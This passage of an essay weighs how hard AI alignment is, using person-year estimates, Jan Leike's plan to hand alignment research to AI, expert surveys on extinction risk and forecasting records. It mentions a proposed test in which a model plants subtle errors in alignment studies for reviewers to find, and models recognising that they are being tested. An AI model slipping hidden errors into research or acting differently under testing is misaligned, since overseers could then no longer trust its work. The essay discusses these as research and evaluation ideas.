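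Hubinger thinks alignment would be about as hard as building the steam engine if developers only had to train away bad behaviour they can easily detect. He doesn't think the evidence has ruled out alignment being as hard as the Apollo program, and he is somewhat sceptical that it is as hard as solving P versus NP.

In early 2026, another alignment researcher tried to put numbers on the scale by asking language models to estimate how many years of full-time work each problem had taken.

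| Problem | Estimated person-years |
| --- | --- |
| Making steam engines safe, 1700–1900 | 15,000–30,000 |
| Rocketry up to the end of Apollo | About 3.5 million |
| P versus NP, from 1971 until now | 3,000–6,000, still unsolved |
| AI alignment and safety, from 2001 until now | 3,600–27,000, still unsolved |

The researcher guessed that alignment was 10% to 20% finished. Combined with the range in the table, this implies that solving it would take 18,000 to 270,000 person-years in total, which is between the effort spent on steam engine safety and a tenth of the effort spent on Apollo. If the field kept growing by 20% a year, alignment would be only 25% to 50% finished after five years.

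These figures are very rough. Claude and ChatGPT gave estimates for alignment that barely overlapped, and the researcher could not find out why. The steam and Apollo figures also measure different things, since the steam figure covers only safety work, while the Apollo figure includes everything needed to build the rockets. The crucial "10% to 20%" is a gut feeling, because nobody can say what fraction of a problem is finished without knowing what the solution looks like.

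Person-years are a poor measure of difficulty. P versus NP has absorbed less work than steam boilers did, but hiring 100,000 more mathematicians might not have settled it. AI labour makes the unit even less useful, because after the proofs of 2026 nobody can sensibly convert a week's work by a large team of AI agents into human years. Person-years also don't measure the harm a mistake can do. Engineers learned to make boilers safe over two centuries, during which many boilers exploded.

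### Letting AI do the research

A problem the size of the Apollo program might take only a few years if AI can do most of the remaining work. Jan Leike has planned to use AI this way since at least July 2023, when he helped lead OpenAI's superalignment team. AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023) describes the team's goal as solving alignment for superintelligent AI within four years by building a trustworthy AI researcher of about human ability and having it solve the rest.

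The four years end in July 2027. OpenAI disbanded the team after ten months, but Leike took the idea to Anthropic, and in January 2026 he wrote that such a researcher was "in sight". By then Claude was writing almost all of his team's research code. In an informal poll around November 2025, Anthropic's alignment managers said they would give up 10% to 25% of their staff to keep their AI tools. The tools were contributing substantially but were still a long way from replacing the researchers.

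Leike mainly argues that people need only build a model that is as good at alignment research as they are, and that they can trust to do it, rather than align a superintelligence themselves. He expects this to be manageable because alignment researchers are experts in the work they would be checking. In 2023 he told 80,000 Hours that for many tasks, including alignment research, evaluating an answer is easier than producing it.

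Mathematics now strongly supports that premise, but in mathematics a computer can check every step. Leike admits that Anthropic spent much of 2025 on tasks whose answers are hard to judge and made little progress, for reasons it doesn't really understand. He hopes to get around this by focusing on areas of alignment research with measurable results and having models repeat the most interesting experiments many times.

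Repeating the work with copies of one model, or with closely related models, may not help much, because they would tend to share their errors. A reader of Leike's essay pointed out that human science corrects itself because different groups make different mistakes. Even so, Knight and Leveson's students made the same mistakes when working separately on a short, well-specified program. Research also requires judgement throughout, including about what to plot and which odd results to mention, so reviewers can't isolate the doubtful parts and check only those.

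Dickens calls the plan horrifyingly bad because it relies on an untried method to solve a problem of unknown difficulty. Hubinger calls it "a very good plan", but wants people to keep working on the hardest questions too. The AI doing the research must be aligned, which may require solving some of those questions first. People who haven't studied the questions won't be able to tell whether its work is good. The AI might also need more time than a race between companies allows.

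In March 2026, commenters on *Suppose AI assistants similar to Claude transform the economy. Now what?* thought automated alignment research now looked viable, but expected most of the danger to come from far more capable systems a few years later.

Researchers could test the plan before relying on it by taking sound alignment studies, having a model insert subtle errors into half of them, and measuring how many of the errors reviewers catch. If reviewers catch a smaller share with each new model, the errors are becoming harder to find more quickly than the reviewers are improving.

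### Surveys and forecasts

Asking many experts reduces the influence of any one person's philosophy or employer. The largest surveys are about catastrophe, which also depends on timing, politics and misuse, so they are less informative about alignment itself.

| Who answered | When | Question | Median answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 89 forecasters with strong records, in a tournament | 2022 | Will AI cause human extinction by 2100? | 0.4% |
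| Experts in the same tournament | 2022 | The same | 3% |
| 2,778 authors of AI research papers, in AI Impacts' survey | Autumn 2023 | Will AI cause extinction or similarly severe, permanent disempowerment? | 5% or 10%, depending on wording |
| 59 people at a summit on existential risk | February 2026 | Will extinction or permanent disempowerment occur before 2100, from any cause? | 25% |

The highest answer comes from people, most of whom had chosen to work on the danger, and it covers only those who agreed to share their responses. Their individual estimates ranged from 5% to 95%. They also disagreed about what disempowerment meant, and some didn't count a future in which AI systems were in charge but preserved human values.

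Working at an AI company probably biases people toward optimism. Dickens knows of nobody at a leading company who puts the chance of doom above 50%, and suspects that pessimists don't reach powerful positions there. Some people with a stake in AI still give high numbers. Transformer reports that Amodei has put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25%.

The wording of a survey question can affect the results as much as the choice of respondents. In the 2023 survey, researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When the question asked about every occupation instead, the 50% date was 2116. The 69-year gap suggests that the researchers had no settled view of the future.

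A forecast can be more useful if it depends on what people do. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the safety group Redwood Research, has written that political will for international coordination and large investments in safety could reduce the existential risk from misalignment to 7%. An observer can check whether governments are meeting those conditions, as someone in 1985 could have checked whether the United States had built the tokamak in its fusion plan.

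Forecasts of AI capabilities have a poor record. In the 2022 tournament, the median forecaster with a strong record expected AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the median expert expected 2030. Models reached that standard in 2025. The experts were closer, but this is little reason to prefer their higher estimate of the risk, because the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, found that people who did better on its short-term questions were neither more nor less worried about extinction.

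Few forecasts about alignment have been checked against what happened later. Hubinger's are an exception. He and his colleagues argued in early 2023 that learning to predict text was unlikely to produce a model with dangerous goals of its own, and this has held up so far. Other experts could build a record by predicting, before each new model comes out, how often it will recognise that it is being tested or how many planted flaws auditors will find. Within a few years, observers would know whose judgement about alignment had been reliable.
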